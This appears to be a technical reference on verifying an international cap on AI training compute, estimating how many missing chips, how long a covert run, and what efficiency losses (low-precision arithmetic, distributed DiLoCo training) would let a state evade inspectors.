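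The formula fits pretraining much better than reinforcement learning. Reflection's main reinforcement learning campaign occupied about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, or some 800 chip-years, more than twice as many as pretraining. Roughly 80 percent of that hardware generated attempts at tasks for the model to learn from, and the rest updated the model's weights. If an agreement counts only the operations used to update weights, a violator who does much of the training with reinforcement learning needs several times more chips than the formula predicts.

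### 16-, 8- and 4-bit arithmetic

Training has usually used 16-bit numbers, but an H100 also handles 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added 4-bit. Each step down in precision raises the peak speed. On the GB300, the 4-bit peak is three times the 8-bit peak, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), and so about six times the 16-bit peak.

The gain in training is much smaller. Only some of the matrix multiplications can use the 4-bit format. Other steps need more precision, and waiting for memory or for other chips takes as long as before. If the multiplications suited to 4-bit take 60 percent of the time in a 16-bit run, doing them six times faster cuts that part to 10 percent of the original time. The other 40 percent remains, so the run takes half as long.

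Measured gains from 4-bit training bear this out:

- *Quartet II* (2026) reports training 1.48 to 1.68 times as fast as in 16-bit, on eight B200s, with the larger gains for larger models.
- *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) found a gain of 1.47 times on GB200s with Nvidia's standard software and 2.0 times with specially written code.
- *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), on a small model trained on several trillion tokens, gives a gain of about 20 percent.
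- Pedersen and colleagues followed a 30-day run on 6,144 GB200s that switched several times between a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic and 16-bit alone. The speed stayed roughly the same.

The first two results come from short tests on a few chips and the last from a full production run, which suggests that the gain shrinks at scale. But a run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer than 6,144 chips, so the small tests may be the better guide to it.

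Nvidia has shown that training in low-precision arithmetic need not spoil a model. It pretrained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, with 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens. The run took 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the draft cap. The engineers kept the last 15 percent of the network and several sensitive parts in higher precision. When they switched copies of the model to 16-bit at three points in the run, the error in predicting text fell by less than 0.4 percent on average.

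The run went wrong twice. The first failure, after about 8 trillion tokens, came from a shortcut elsewhere in the software, which added up corrections to the weights in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. The engineers never found the cause of the second, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to 16-bit did not fix it, and they ended the run earlier than planned. A team copying the recipe would know about both problems in advance.

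The draft agreement counts an 8-bit operation in full, so 8-bit arithmetic could in theory halve the chip time needed to reach the cap. Measured gains from 4-bit arithmetic suggest that saving a third is more realistic, though a team that writes its own low-level code could save half.

For an H100, a cautious inspector could assume 55 percent utilization, roughly the highest value reported, and a further 50 percent speedup from 8-bit arithmetic. The chip would then produce about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP per year, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 39 chip-years instead of 80. No disclosed large run has come close to this throughput per chip. But inspectors are trying to rule out a hidden run by a capable adversary, and each assumption is plausible for a small, well-prepared run.

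The uncertainty is wider for newer chips. Scher and colleagues estimated the cost of training runs by assuming that B200s run at 50 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 7 × 10^22 FLOP per chip-year. Reflection got about 0.9 × 10^22 from similar chips, roughly an eighth as much. The fastest test in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* ran at a rate equivalent to 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP per chip-year, but only for a few dozen steps on 32 chips. The speed that Scher and colleagues assume is therefore physically possible, but nobody has shown that a team can sustain it for months. Reaching the cap would take 14 chip-years at their rate and 110 at Reflection's.

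### Chip generations

The table below lists the dense 16-bit peak speed and memory of the main accelerators, with the chip-years each would need for 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need one hundredth as many chip-years. The figures for Rubin, the Ascend 910C and Ironwood are approximate, and those for Rubin are the preliminary ones Nvidia gave when it announced the chip.

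| Chip | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | H100-equivalents | Chip-years for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 40 or 80 | 0.3 | 25,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 | 80 | 1 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 (2024) | 2,500 | 186 | 2.5 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | about 4,000 | 288 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | about 750 | 128 | 0.8 | 11,000 |
| Google Ironwood TPU (2025) | about 2,300 | 192 | 2.3 | 3,400 |

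For any other chip, divide 7.9 million by its dense 16-bit peak in trillions of operations per second.

The last column assumes that every chip reaches the same share of its peak speed. This makes the H100-equivalent misleading, because peak speed has grown faster than the speed of the memory and networks that feed the arithmetic units. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) compared Nvidia's B200 with the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. The B200's peak speed is more than twice the H200's, but it trained a small language model only 1.55 times as fast. By the standard conversion, the 368 chip-years Reflection spent on Beam are about 840 H100-equivalent years, while DeepSeek did the same amount of training with 304.

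Counting in H100-equivalents could also understate how much training a stock of new chips can do, if software comes to make fuller use of 4-bit arithmetic. The unit is based on 16-bit speed, but the newest chips have improved most in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks.

Memory sets a further limit, which the unit does not account for. During training, the chips have to hold the whole model and the running averages that guide each update. A saved copy of all this for Beam took up 7.7 terabytes. That would fill the memory of nearly 100 H100s or a little over 40 GB200s, with almost no room left for the calculation itself. Smaller models need less, and a team can move some of the data into ordinary computer memory, though this slows training. Still, the formula wrongly implies that a handful of H100-equivalents could train a large model if they ran for decades.

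An accounting tolerance stated as a number of chips loosens each time manufacturers release a faster one. A thousand missing A100s at 40 percent utilization could do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training in a year. A thousand missing GB200s could do eight times as much, but a tolerance of a thousand chips of any kind would treat the two gaps alike. Stating the tolerance in H100-equivalents prevents most of this loosening. It does not account for gains from better software or lower-precision number formats, so the parties would have to review the figure from time to time even if chips stopped improving.

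### Failed chips and spares

A commercial operator replaces chips that break, but someone running unaccounted-for chips might have no supplier and would need spares from the start, which would raise the number of chips required.

Meta's account of Llama 3 has the most detailed public record of failures on H100s. Training on up to 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty chips and another 120 to the chips' memory, control processors, cooling contacts or silent errors. The 54 days amount to about 2,400 chip-years, so faulty chips caused interruptions at a yearly rate of about 6 percent of chips, or 11 percent with the other 120 included.

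These are interruptions, and many of the chips involved probably worked again after a reset or repair, so 6 to 11 percent is better read as a high estimate of the share of chips permanently lost each year. Failure rates also differ between clusters and over time. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 A100s where the rate varied sevenfold. Sources disagree about whether H100s are more reliable than A100s. *TrainMover* cites an estimate that H100s run twice as long between failures as A100s, while *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that memory errors are about three times as frequent on the H100.

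To keep 80 chips working throughout a one-year run of 80 chip-years, the operator should expect to lose five to nine chips. With so few chips, losses could be noticeably higher by chance, so the operator would need nine to 14 spares to be 95 percent sure of having enough. Alternatively, the operator could start with 83 to 85 chips and let the cluster shrink. That would still supply 80 chip-years, because chips that fail have on average already done half a year's work. For a one-year run of 8,000 chip-years, the expected losses are about 490 to 890 chips, and chance makes little difference.

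Chips temporarily out of service add to this. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error records from an American research cluster to project that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover failures. Tightly linking chips increases the loss, because one failure can put a whole group out of use. Reflection kept eight of the 72 chips in each rack as spares, one for every eight working chips, although the spares ran less urgent jobs until needed.

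Spares therefore add 5 to 20 percent to the number of chips, much less than the doubling or halving that comes from uncertainty about utilization. Inspectors looking for the smallest sufficient number can leave spares out. However, they cannot assume that missing chips have stopped working just because they are a few years old. Even if 11 percent of the surviving chips failed permanently every year, about half would still work after six years.

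## How long a covert run could last

A run of 80 chip-years can use 960 chips for a month or 40 chips for two years, so the longer a covert run could last, the fewer missing chips inspectors can ignore.

The table shows how the number of chips needed falls as the run gets longer. It covers a run of 10^26 FLOP and a run at the draft agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP. For the run at the cap, it uses both the ordinary estimate of 80 chip-years and the cautious estimate of 39.

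| Run length | Chips for 10^24 FLOP (39 chip-years) | Chips for 10^24 FLOP (80 chip-years) | Chips for 10^26 FLOP (8,000 chip-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 470 | 960 | 96,000 |
| 6 months | 78 | 160 | 16,000 |
| 1 year | 39 | 80 | 8,000 |
| 2 years | 20 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 5 years | 8 | 16 | 1,600 |

The number of chips needed falls by a factor of 60 from the first row of the table to the last as the run gets longer. The ordinary and cautious estimates of chip output differ by only a factor of two, so inspectors have more reason to focus on run length than on utilization.

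### The longest sensible run

Commercial runs are a poor guide to how long a covert run could last, because companies with thousands of chips and close rivals finish quickly. Reflection, for example, pretrained Beam in 22 days. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and expects economic pressure to stop runs from getting longer once they reach around nine months.

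The reasoning behind that limit comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a developer must finish a model by a fixed date D and has a fixed sum to spend on chips. An early start leaves more time for computing, while a late start buys better chips. If the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S yields, per dollar,

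compute = H₀ × e^(gS) × (D − S)

where H₀ is the speed a dollar buys at time zero. A short delay raises the middle term at a rate of g and lowers the last at a rate of 1/(D − S). The gain and the loss balance when the run's length, D − S, equals 1/g. If a run is longer than that, the developer would have done more computing by waiting and buying better chips.

Better algorithms and growing budgets reward waiting in the same way, so their growth rates add to the hardware rate:

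T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

T is the length in years of the longest sensible run, and the three rates are for hardware, software and investment. Each is a continuous rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, applies the formula both to the present market and to a world under the draft agreement. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft. At present, the computing speed that a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of pretraining algorithms threefold and spending on the largest runs 3.5-fold:

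T = 1 / (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) = 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months

Under the agreement, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6 percent for hardware, 50 percent for software and 3 percent for spending:

T = 1 / (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) = 2.03 years, or about 740 days

Anyone who puts the percentages straight into the formula, as 0.06, 0.50 and 0.03, gets about 620 days instead.

A run of 80 chip-years requires about 210 chips if it lasts 4.5 months, but only about 40 if it lasts 740 days. An agreement that slows AI progress keeps longer runs worthwhile, so smaller gaps in the chip inventory matter.

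The result depends heavily on which kinds of growth an analyst includes:

| Case | Hardware | Software | Spending | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, hardware only | 1.32x | none | none | 3.6 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, hardware and software | 1.32x | 1.7x | none | 1.2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all three | 1.32x | 1.7x | 2.8x | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI's update | 1.35x | 3x | none | 8.6 months |
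| Rahman, present market | 1.37x | 3x | 3.5x | 4.5 months |
| Rahman, under the agreement | 1.06x | 1.5x | 1.03x | 24 months |

Epoch AI's estimate is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The estimate leaves out spending because developers can now add newly bought chips partway through a run, so they do not have to wait for the whole budget before starting.

### Would a violator wait for better hardware?

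A company can use the formula to find which run gets the most computing done by a given date. A violator under a halt has fewer reasons to wait. Under the draft agreement, officials track each new AI chip from the factory, so a violator has to rely mainly on chips that the first inventory missed. Better chips may exist a year later, but the violator can't count on getting any, so g_H drops out of the sum. g_I drops out too, because a larger budget is of little use when there are no chips to buy.

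Better software is then the only reason to delay starting the run. If software improves by 50 percent a year, the limit on the run's length is 1/ln(1.5), or about two and a half years.

That 50 percent is a judgment about how much research would continue despite a ban. Rahman chose the growth rates after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, whose agreement aims to stop progress in algorithms and hardware completely. Algorithms account for more than four-fifths of Rahman's total growth rate, so the 740 days depend mostly on this guess. A violator would have less reason to hurry if the agreement stopped more research. If algorithms improved by 25 percent a year, the same calculation would give 3.2 years, and with no improvement in algorithms it would give 11.

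Unlike the developer in the formula, a violator may want to reach a fixed goal as soon as possible. Suppose a run would take L years if it started today, and algorithms improve at a continuous annual rate g. Delaying the start by one month then shortens the run by about g × L months, so the run finishes sooner only if L is greater than 1/g. If algorithms improve by 50 percent a year (g ≈ 0.41), waiting helps only if the run would otherwise take more than about two and a half years. If the goal is to pass the cap, waiting never helps, because 10^24 FLOP is the same amount of arithmetic whatever the algorithm.

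A run can also change its hardware and methods partway through. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that developers routinely save their progress and can resume with improved methods. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps adding better chips during the run but stays with the original algorithms. The limit in that case is 10.2 months, compared with 6.5 months when the developer cannot add chips. Because a run can stop and resume, inspectors should count the total chip-years that missing chips could have accumulated, even if they are sure that no unbroken run took place.

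Sevilla and colleagues offer their formula as an upper bound on run length for impressive models, since a slower developer falls behind the leaders. That reason would not apply under a halt, which Scher and colleagues expect could last for decades, because the leaders would not be advancing. Chips also fail too rarely to end a run soon. The length of a covert run is therefore limited by the concealment period, the time until other parties discover the run.

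### Finding a facility of a given size

Spreading a training run over a longer period on fewer chips reduces the power it draws at any moment but not the total electricity it uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. That is 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of cooling and other equipment. At this rate, a run of 80 chip-years uses about 840,000 kilowatt-hours. If it runs for six months on 160 chips, it draws about 190 kilowatts, as much as 175 homes.

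*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection changes with the size of a facility. It uses a rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's judgments for a site whose owner does not try to hide it.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Can inspectors find it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very unlikely from outside | No distinctive outward sign; millions of ordinary businesses in the United States are of similar size |
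| 1,000 | 1 MW | Difficult | Its cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel; between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centers are at least this large |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly yes | Satellite images show unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building; 335 to 1,325 data centers are larger |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | The same signs on a much larger scale |

If the owner is trying to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten no longer rule out undiscovered facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Rahman, however, writes that frontier-scale data centers cannot be hidden. Neither view has been tested, since no state is known to have tried to hide one.

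The boundary at 10,000 rests on thin evidence from one open-source project, which trained software to recognize data centers in satellite images. The software found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show where detection begins to fail, and the test set had no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those publicly known.

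Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They expect that a state that already had the chips could probably hide a group of 5,000, and that the group's 6-megawatt power draw would be too small to reveal it. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory in preference to searching for data centers. The two studies are not fully independent, because both take the number of data centers in the world from the same 2023 survey.

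Inspectors should also state the boundary in megawatts. According to Scher and Thiergart, chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. After four years at that rate, chips with the combined speed of 10,000 H100s would draw about 1.5 megawatts, which is in the range where the satellite test failed.

For a run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, these limits offer almost no protection. Such a run takes 80 chip-years, which 10,000 H100s could finish in three days. If the run lasts a month or more, it needs fewer than 1,000 chips, and a cluster that small is hard to find from outside even when nobody is hiding it. At 10^26 FLOP, a six-month run needs 16,000 chips and a one-year run needs 8,000, so a violator would have a reason to choose a slower run if inspectors were searching for large facilities.

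Inspectors would have other sources, including staff who come forward, company records and intelligence services. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats imagery as one of several methods. These sources also become less useful as a site shrinks, since smaller sites have fewer employees and leave fewer records. The hardest part of the estimate is how quickly they would expose a covert run. The closest evidence comes from secret weapons programs.

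### How long secret weapons work stayed hidden

Nuclear inspectors find undeclared sites mainly by following leads rather than by searching. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), they combine voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies with their own limited information, and investigate once they have a suspect site. Some well-known cases show how long detection can take, though their starting dates are approximate.

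| Program or site | Work began | Came to light | Time hidden | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat) | 1973 | 1989 | 16 years | A senior scientist defected |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Inspections after the Gulf War |
| Syrian reactor at Al Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Israeli intelligence |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years | Announcement by Western governments |
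| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz | 2001 | 2002 | 1 to 2 years | Announcement by an exile group |

Iraq is the most discouraging example for inspectors. Throughout its covert programme, it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material. The Agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites only afterwards, partly because of what it had missed in Iraq.

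These periods could be too short or too long. The table omits programs that nobody ever discovered, which makes concealment look shorter than it is. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and disclosed them only in 1993, after dismantling them, although other governments had long been suspicious. But governments often know about a site well before they say so. Western intelligence services were watching Fordow before the announcement in 2009, so the public date overstates how long it stayed secret.

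An enrichment plant or reactor also takes years to build and needs unusual materials, and construction accounts for much of the time in the table. A few hundred accelerators can go into an existing building, and a run at the cap could be over before the equivalent nuclear project had finished its foundations. Chip inspectors would have one advantage that the nuclear inspectors in these cases lacked. They would have a count of production, from which they could learn that chips were missing before they knew where to look.

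None of the five historical cases clearly came to light in under a year, so an inspector has little reason to assume that a covert run would. Two years is a reasonable planning figure. It is toward the short end of the historical cases and, by coincidence, close to Rahman's 740 days. A cautious inspector would also calculate the result for five years.

A five-year run at the cap would take 16 chips by the ordinary estimate, which is the most the draft agreement lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility. Memory might not prevent such a run, since one of Rahman's simulated configurations holds a 91-billion-parameter model on 16 H100s. If the parties think a five-year run is plausible, the rule on small clusters is a problem, and an inventory of larger clusters can't solve it.

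Much longer periods appear in work on Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay published in July, reports the group's estimate that a covert project using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors fail to find would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That is a far larger undertaking than one run above a cap, so the estimate is little help in judging how long such a run would take. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

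The essay also points out that agreements end. The START and New START nuclear weapons treaties together lasted decades, but the 2015 Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. Once an agreement collapses, nobody has to hide a run, so the agreement's expected life is an upper limit on the concealment period.

### Exposure over a whole run

Rahman describes a tradeoff for violators. A longer run gives whistleblowers and investigators more time to expose it, but a faster run needs more hardware, money and sites, all of which attract attention. Rahman expects some violators, including those training the most capable models, to accept long runs.

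A simple model, which is this reference's own, shows what decides between them. Let J be the size of the job in chip-years and N the number of chips, so that the run lasts J/N years. Suppose the rate of discovery, in expected discoveries per year, is c × N^a. Here c sets the general level of vigilance, and a describes how fast the danger of discovery grows with size. If a is 1, twice as many chips are twice as likely to attract attention in any given week. Multiplying the rate by the length of the run gives the total exposure:

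exposure = c × N^a × J/N = c × J × N^(a−1)

The probability that someone discovers the run before it ends is 1 − e^(−exposure).

When a is greater than 1, exposure rises with the number of chips, so inspectors should plan for a long run on few chips. If a is less than 1, exposure falls as chips are added, and they should plan for a short run on many chips. The number of chips doesn't affect exposure when a is exactly 1.

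For example, a job of 80 chip-years would take 160 chips six months. If that run has a 22 percent chance of discovery, its exposure is 0.25. The other entries follow from the formula.

| Run | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chips for 2 years | 39% | 22% | 12% |
| 160 chips for 6 months | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 960 chips for 1 month | 10% | 22% | 46% |

Nobody has measured a, but the evidence on facilities suggests that a changes with the size of the site. Between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site goes from hard to distinguish to mostly detectable, which points to a value above 1. Between 100 and 1,000, the outward signs are weak and discovery depends more on people. A site with ten times the chips does not need ten times the staff, so a is probably below 1 in this range. If so, the run to plan for is short and large at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and long and small at a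 cap of 10^26.

The model leaves out the time before training starts. Missing chips are exposed to discovery from the day they go missing, while their owner is still installing them and testing the software. Adding a preparation time of s years changes the formula to

exposure = c × N^a × (J/N + s)

The extra term grows with the number of chips, so a very short run on a very large group of chips no longer has the lowest exposure. For values of a between 0 and 1, exposure is lowest when the run lasts s × a/(1 − a) years. With six months of preparation (s = 0.5) and a equal to 0.5, the run with the lowest exposure lasts six months.

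The model also treats the rate of discovery as constant, although one tip can lead to another and a covert team may become more or less careful over time. It is useful for showing which assumption matters. Inspectors who disagree about long and short runs are probably disagreeing about *a*, and they could gather evidence on it, for example by testing how often analysts find known facilities of different sizes.

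A verifier has to consider long runs because they determine the smallest gap in the chip inventory that could be enough to reach the cap, and short runs because they determine how often inspectors have to check.

### Inspection intervals

Suppose chips disappear from a declared site just after a count. The owner has until the next count before inspectors notice, plus the time they need to respond. A job of J chip-years can finish within that time if the number of missing chips is at least

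J / (interval + response time)

with both times in years. Allowing one month for the response gives these figures for a run at the cap:

| Time between counts | Chips needed (39 chip-years) | Chips needed (80 chip-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 234 | 480 |
| 3 months | 117 | 240 |
| 1 year | 36 | 74 |

The three intervals come from the IAEA's timeliness goals for different kinds of nuclear material. For chips, the parties can choose between frequent counts with a looser tolerance and rare counts with a stricter one. A month's delay in responding reduces the margin as much as a month between counts, so slow diplomacy can cancel out the benefit of monthly inspections.

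Chips can also do forbidden work without leaving their declared site. Counting the chips would not reveal this, but the snapshots of model weights that Shavit proposes could, if the owner keeps each one until the next inspection.

The chance that a random snapshot comes from the forbidden run equals the run's share of all chip-time at the site, so doubling the run's chips doubles the rate of discovery. This is the case in the exposure model where a equals 1, and a violator gains nothing by making the run longer or shorter.

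If an owner with 100,000 declared chips devotes 80 chip-years to a forbidden run during one year, the run occupies 0.08 percent of the owner's chip-time. Inspectors would need to check about 2,900 random snapshots for a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one from the run, assuming they recognize it. If the run falls within a single quarter, its share of that quarter's chip-time is four times as large, and about 720 snapshots are enough for the same chance. Quarterly inspections therefore take about the same work over a year as one annual inspection, and they find the run sooner.

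Recounts and snapshots do not help with chips that inspectors never found. A run on those chips could already be under way when the agreement takes effect, and it would continue until a search or a tip exposed it. The history of secret weapons programs suggests a run length of two to five years for these chips, however often inspectors visit the declared sites.

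## How much lost efficiency a covert run could bear

A covert run can bear a loss of efficiency for as long as its owner has spare chips and time. Let N be the number of missing chips, T the concealment period in years, and J the size of an ordinary run in chip-years. The largest efficiency penalty the run could bear is

N × T / J

A state with 1,000 H100-equivalents that inspectors cannot locate would have 2,000 chip-years of computing over two years. At commercial efficiency, a run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about 80 chip-years, so the state could finish one even if its covert run were 25 times less efficient. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 chip-years, so the state could not finish it in two years even at commercial efficiency.

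### Why commercial efficiency is a poor guide

If a training method triples the chip-years a company needs, the company pays three times as much or finishes long after its rivals, so it picks a better method or drops the project. A state seeking secrecy weighs the cost against the value of having the model at all. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 80 chips for a one-year run at the cap cost $2.5 million. Three times as many cost $7.5 million, a small sum for most governments. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, tripling the chips raises the cost from $250 million to $750 million, and governments have paid more than that for single weapons projects.

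A violator also loses less from wasted chip time than a company does because, unlike the company, it cannot openly rent its idle chips to someone else.

Commercial practice therefore shows which methods are best but is little guide to which others would work. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI expects the leading companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford data centers that do the job more efficiently. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a test in which conventional training across distant sites ran at least 10 to 20 times slower than training at one site. The team called that unusable, which it is for Google, but the state with 2,000 chip-years could accept a twentyfold slowdown and still reach the cap.

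The state is limited by its number of chips, since the draft agreement would leave very few more to buy. An inspector should therefore assume that lost efficiency multiplies the number of chips a covert run needs, not that it would stop anyone from trying.

### What each loss costs

*Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, says large-scale central training relies on fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. A covert run might lack any of these, and might also be short of skilled people and good data. Some of these shortfalls would use up extra chip-years, while others would make the model weaker.

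| Loss | Costs chip-years? | Lowers model quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Older chips | Yes, though counting in H100-equivalents already covers most of it | No |
| Mixed chips | Up to about a sixth of chip time in one test | Hardly |
| Slow links between sites | Yes, if chips wait for data | Yes, if sites exchange results less often to avoid waiting |
| Interrupted operation | Yes | Hardly |
| Fewer experts | Yes | Yes |
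| Less data | No | Yes |

The cap counts FLOP, so a poor model trained with 10^24 FLOP breaks the agreement just as a good one does. An inspector who wants to know only whether a covert run could reach the cap can therefore ignore losses in model quality. Those losses matter if the inspector wants to know whether the run could produce a model as good as an ordinary run at the cap would. The team would then need more training to make up the difference, and the efficiency penalty includes that extra training.

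A training run can mix faster and slower chips with little loss of efficiency. The Google team trained a small model on eight groups of chips from two generations of TPU. The slowest group ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team then added more variation in speed. When every group waited for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. When the software instead went ahead with whichever groups were ready after a short grace period, the chips stayed busy all the time and the model scored about the same on tests. Without the grace period, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

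Interruptions mostly make a run take longer. In another of the team's experiments, four groups of chips trained continuously while up to 12 more groups joined and left. The finished model was as good as one trained by the four groups alone with the same total computation. The team also simulated hardware failures on 150,000 chips, each failing about once a year. When the chips were split into eight independent groups, 98 percent of the training time was useful, compared with 88 percent for a single system that could drop failed machines and keep training. A covert run at the cap would use a few hundred chips at most, so it would lose less time to failures.

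The effect of skill is harder to quantify. The avoidable losses in Reflection's first large run suggest that a capable team loses a factor of about 1.5 when doing something for the first time. The team does not have to be large. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet and has nine authors, although dozens of outside participants supplied and ran the machines. The nine did need expertise. When the model stopped improving late in the run, they got it improving again by reducing how strongly each round of updates changed it.

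A lack of data would not prevent a run at the cap. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which at 10^24 FLOP means a model with 91 billion parameters trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all from a public collection of web text. At 10^26 FLOP, the same rule calls for 18 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek and Reflection gathered for their models, and collecting and cleaning that much text takes substantial work. A team with less data can still use the same compute by repeating its data or training a larger model on fewer tokens, but the resulting model will be weaker.

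### Training separate copies and averaging them

The loss from slow links is the most complicated, because a team can choose what form it takes. In ordinary training, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model, process different text, and combine their corrections to the weights after every step. Inside a data center, this takes a fraction of a second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second.

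The best-studied alternative is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with, which gives the change it has made.
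4. The sites send each other these changes and average them.
5. They apply the average to the shared model, usually with momentum, meaning that part of the previous round's change carries over.
6. Every site replaces its own copy with the updated shared model and begins the next round.

With M sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

where θ_old stands for the shared weights at the start of the round and θ_m for the weights at site m after H steps.

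The sites exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth needed to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. With an exchange at every step, sites need about 324 gigabits per second to keep their chips computing half the time. Exchanging data every 100 steps cuts that to 4.3 gigabits per second.

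In the same simulation, a company that wants its chips computing 95 percent of the time needs 72 gigabits per second if it averages every 100 steps. A patient violator could let the chips idle half the time, which would roughly double the chip-years but cut the bandwidth needed to a seventeenth.

Teams can also shrink the messages. When the Google team cut each number it sent from 16 bits to 4, the model's prediction error rose by less than 0.1 percent, but cutting to 2 bits raised the error by 32 percent. Lidin and colleagues still used 2-bit numbers, and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096. Each site kept a running total of what it had left out and added it to later messages, so most of the information eventually arrived.

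Quality suffers because the copies drift apart between averages. Each site trains only on its own text, so its weights move in a direction that partly reflects that text. The Google team found that the changes made at different sites are almost perpendicular. The average of M perpendicular changes of equal length is only 1/√M as long as each of them, or about a third as long for eight sites and an eighth for 64, so much of what each site did cancels out. Software can stretch the average back to full length. With 16 copies, this raised the score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6, compared with 38.2 for central training.

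### Measured losses

Charles and colleagues measured the damage for models from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, with an average every 30 steps. Their yardstick is the loss on text the model has not seen, where lower is better. Their results also make it possible to convert a higher loss into a compute penalty. In central training, loss fell in proportion to the model's size raised to the power −0.0953. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grew with the square of size. Combining the two gives

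compute penalty ≈ (loss with separate copies / loss with central training)^21

By this conversion, which is this reference's own, a loss 1 percent higher costs about 23 percent more compute.

| Model size | Copies | Loss compared with central training | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 8 | +3.9% | 2.2 |
| 550 million | 8 | +1.7% | 1.4 |
| 2.4 billion | 8 | +1.1% | 1.25 |
| 2.4 billion | 4 | +0.3% | 1.06 |
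| 10 billion | 4 | +0.3% | 1.06 |
| 10 billion | 2 | −0.2% | 0.96 |

Charles and colleagues conclude that the method improves with scale. Two copies carry no penalty at the largest model size, and the penalty for eight copies shrinks as models grow, but the evidence for four copies is weaker. The researchers predicted from fitted curves that four copies would beat central training at 10 billion parameters, but in the run itself four copies did slightly worse, and the gap was no smaller than at 2.4 billion. The 10-billion-parameter runs used predicted settings instead of tuned ones, which may explain the shortfall.

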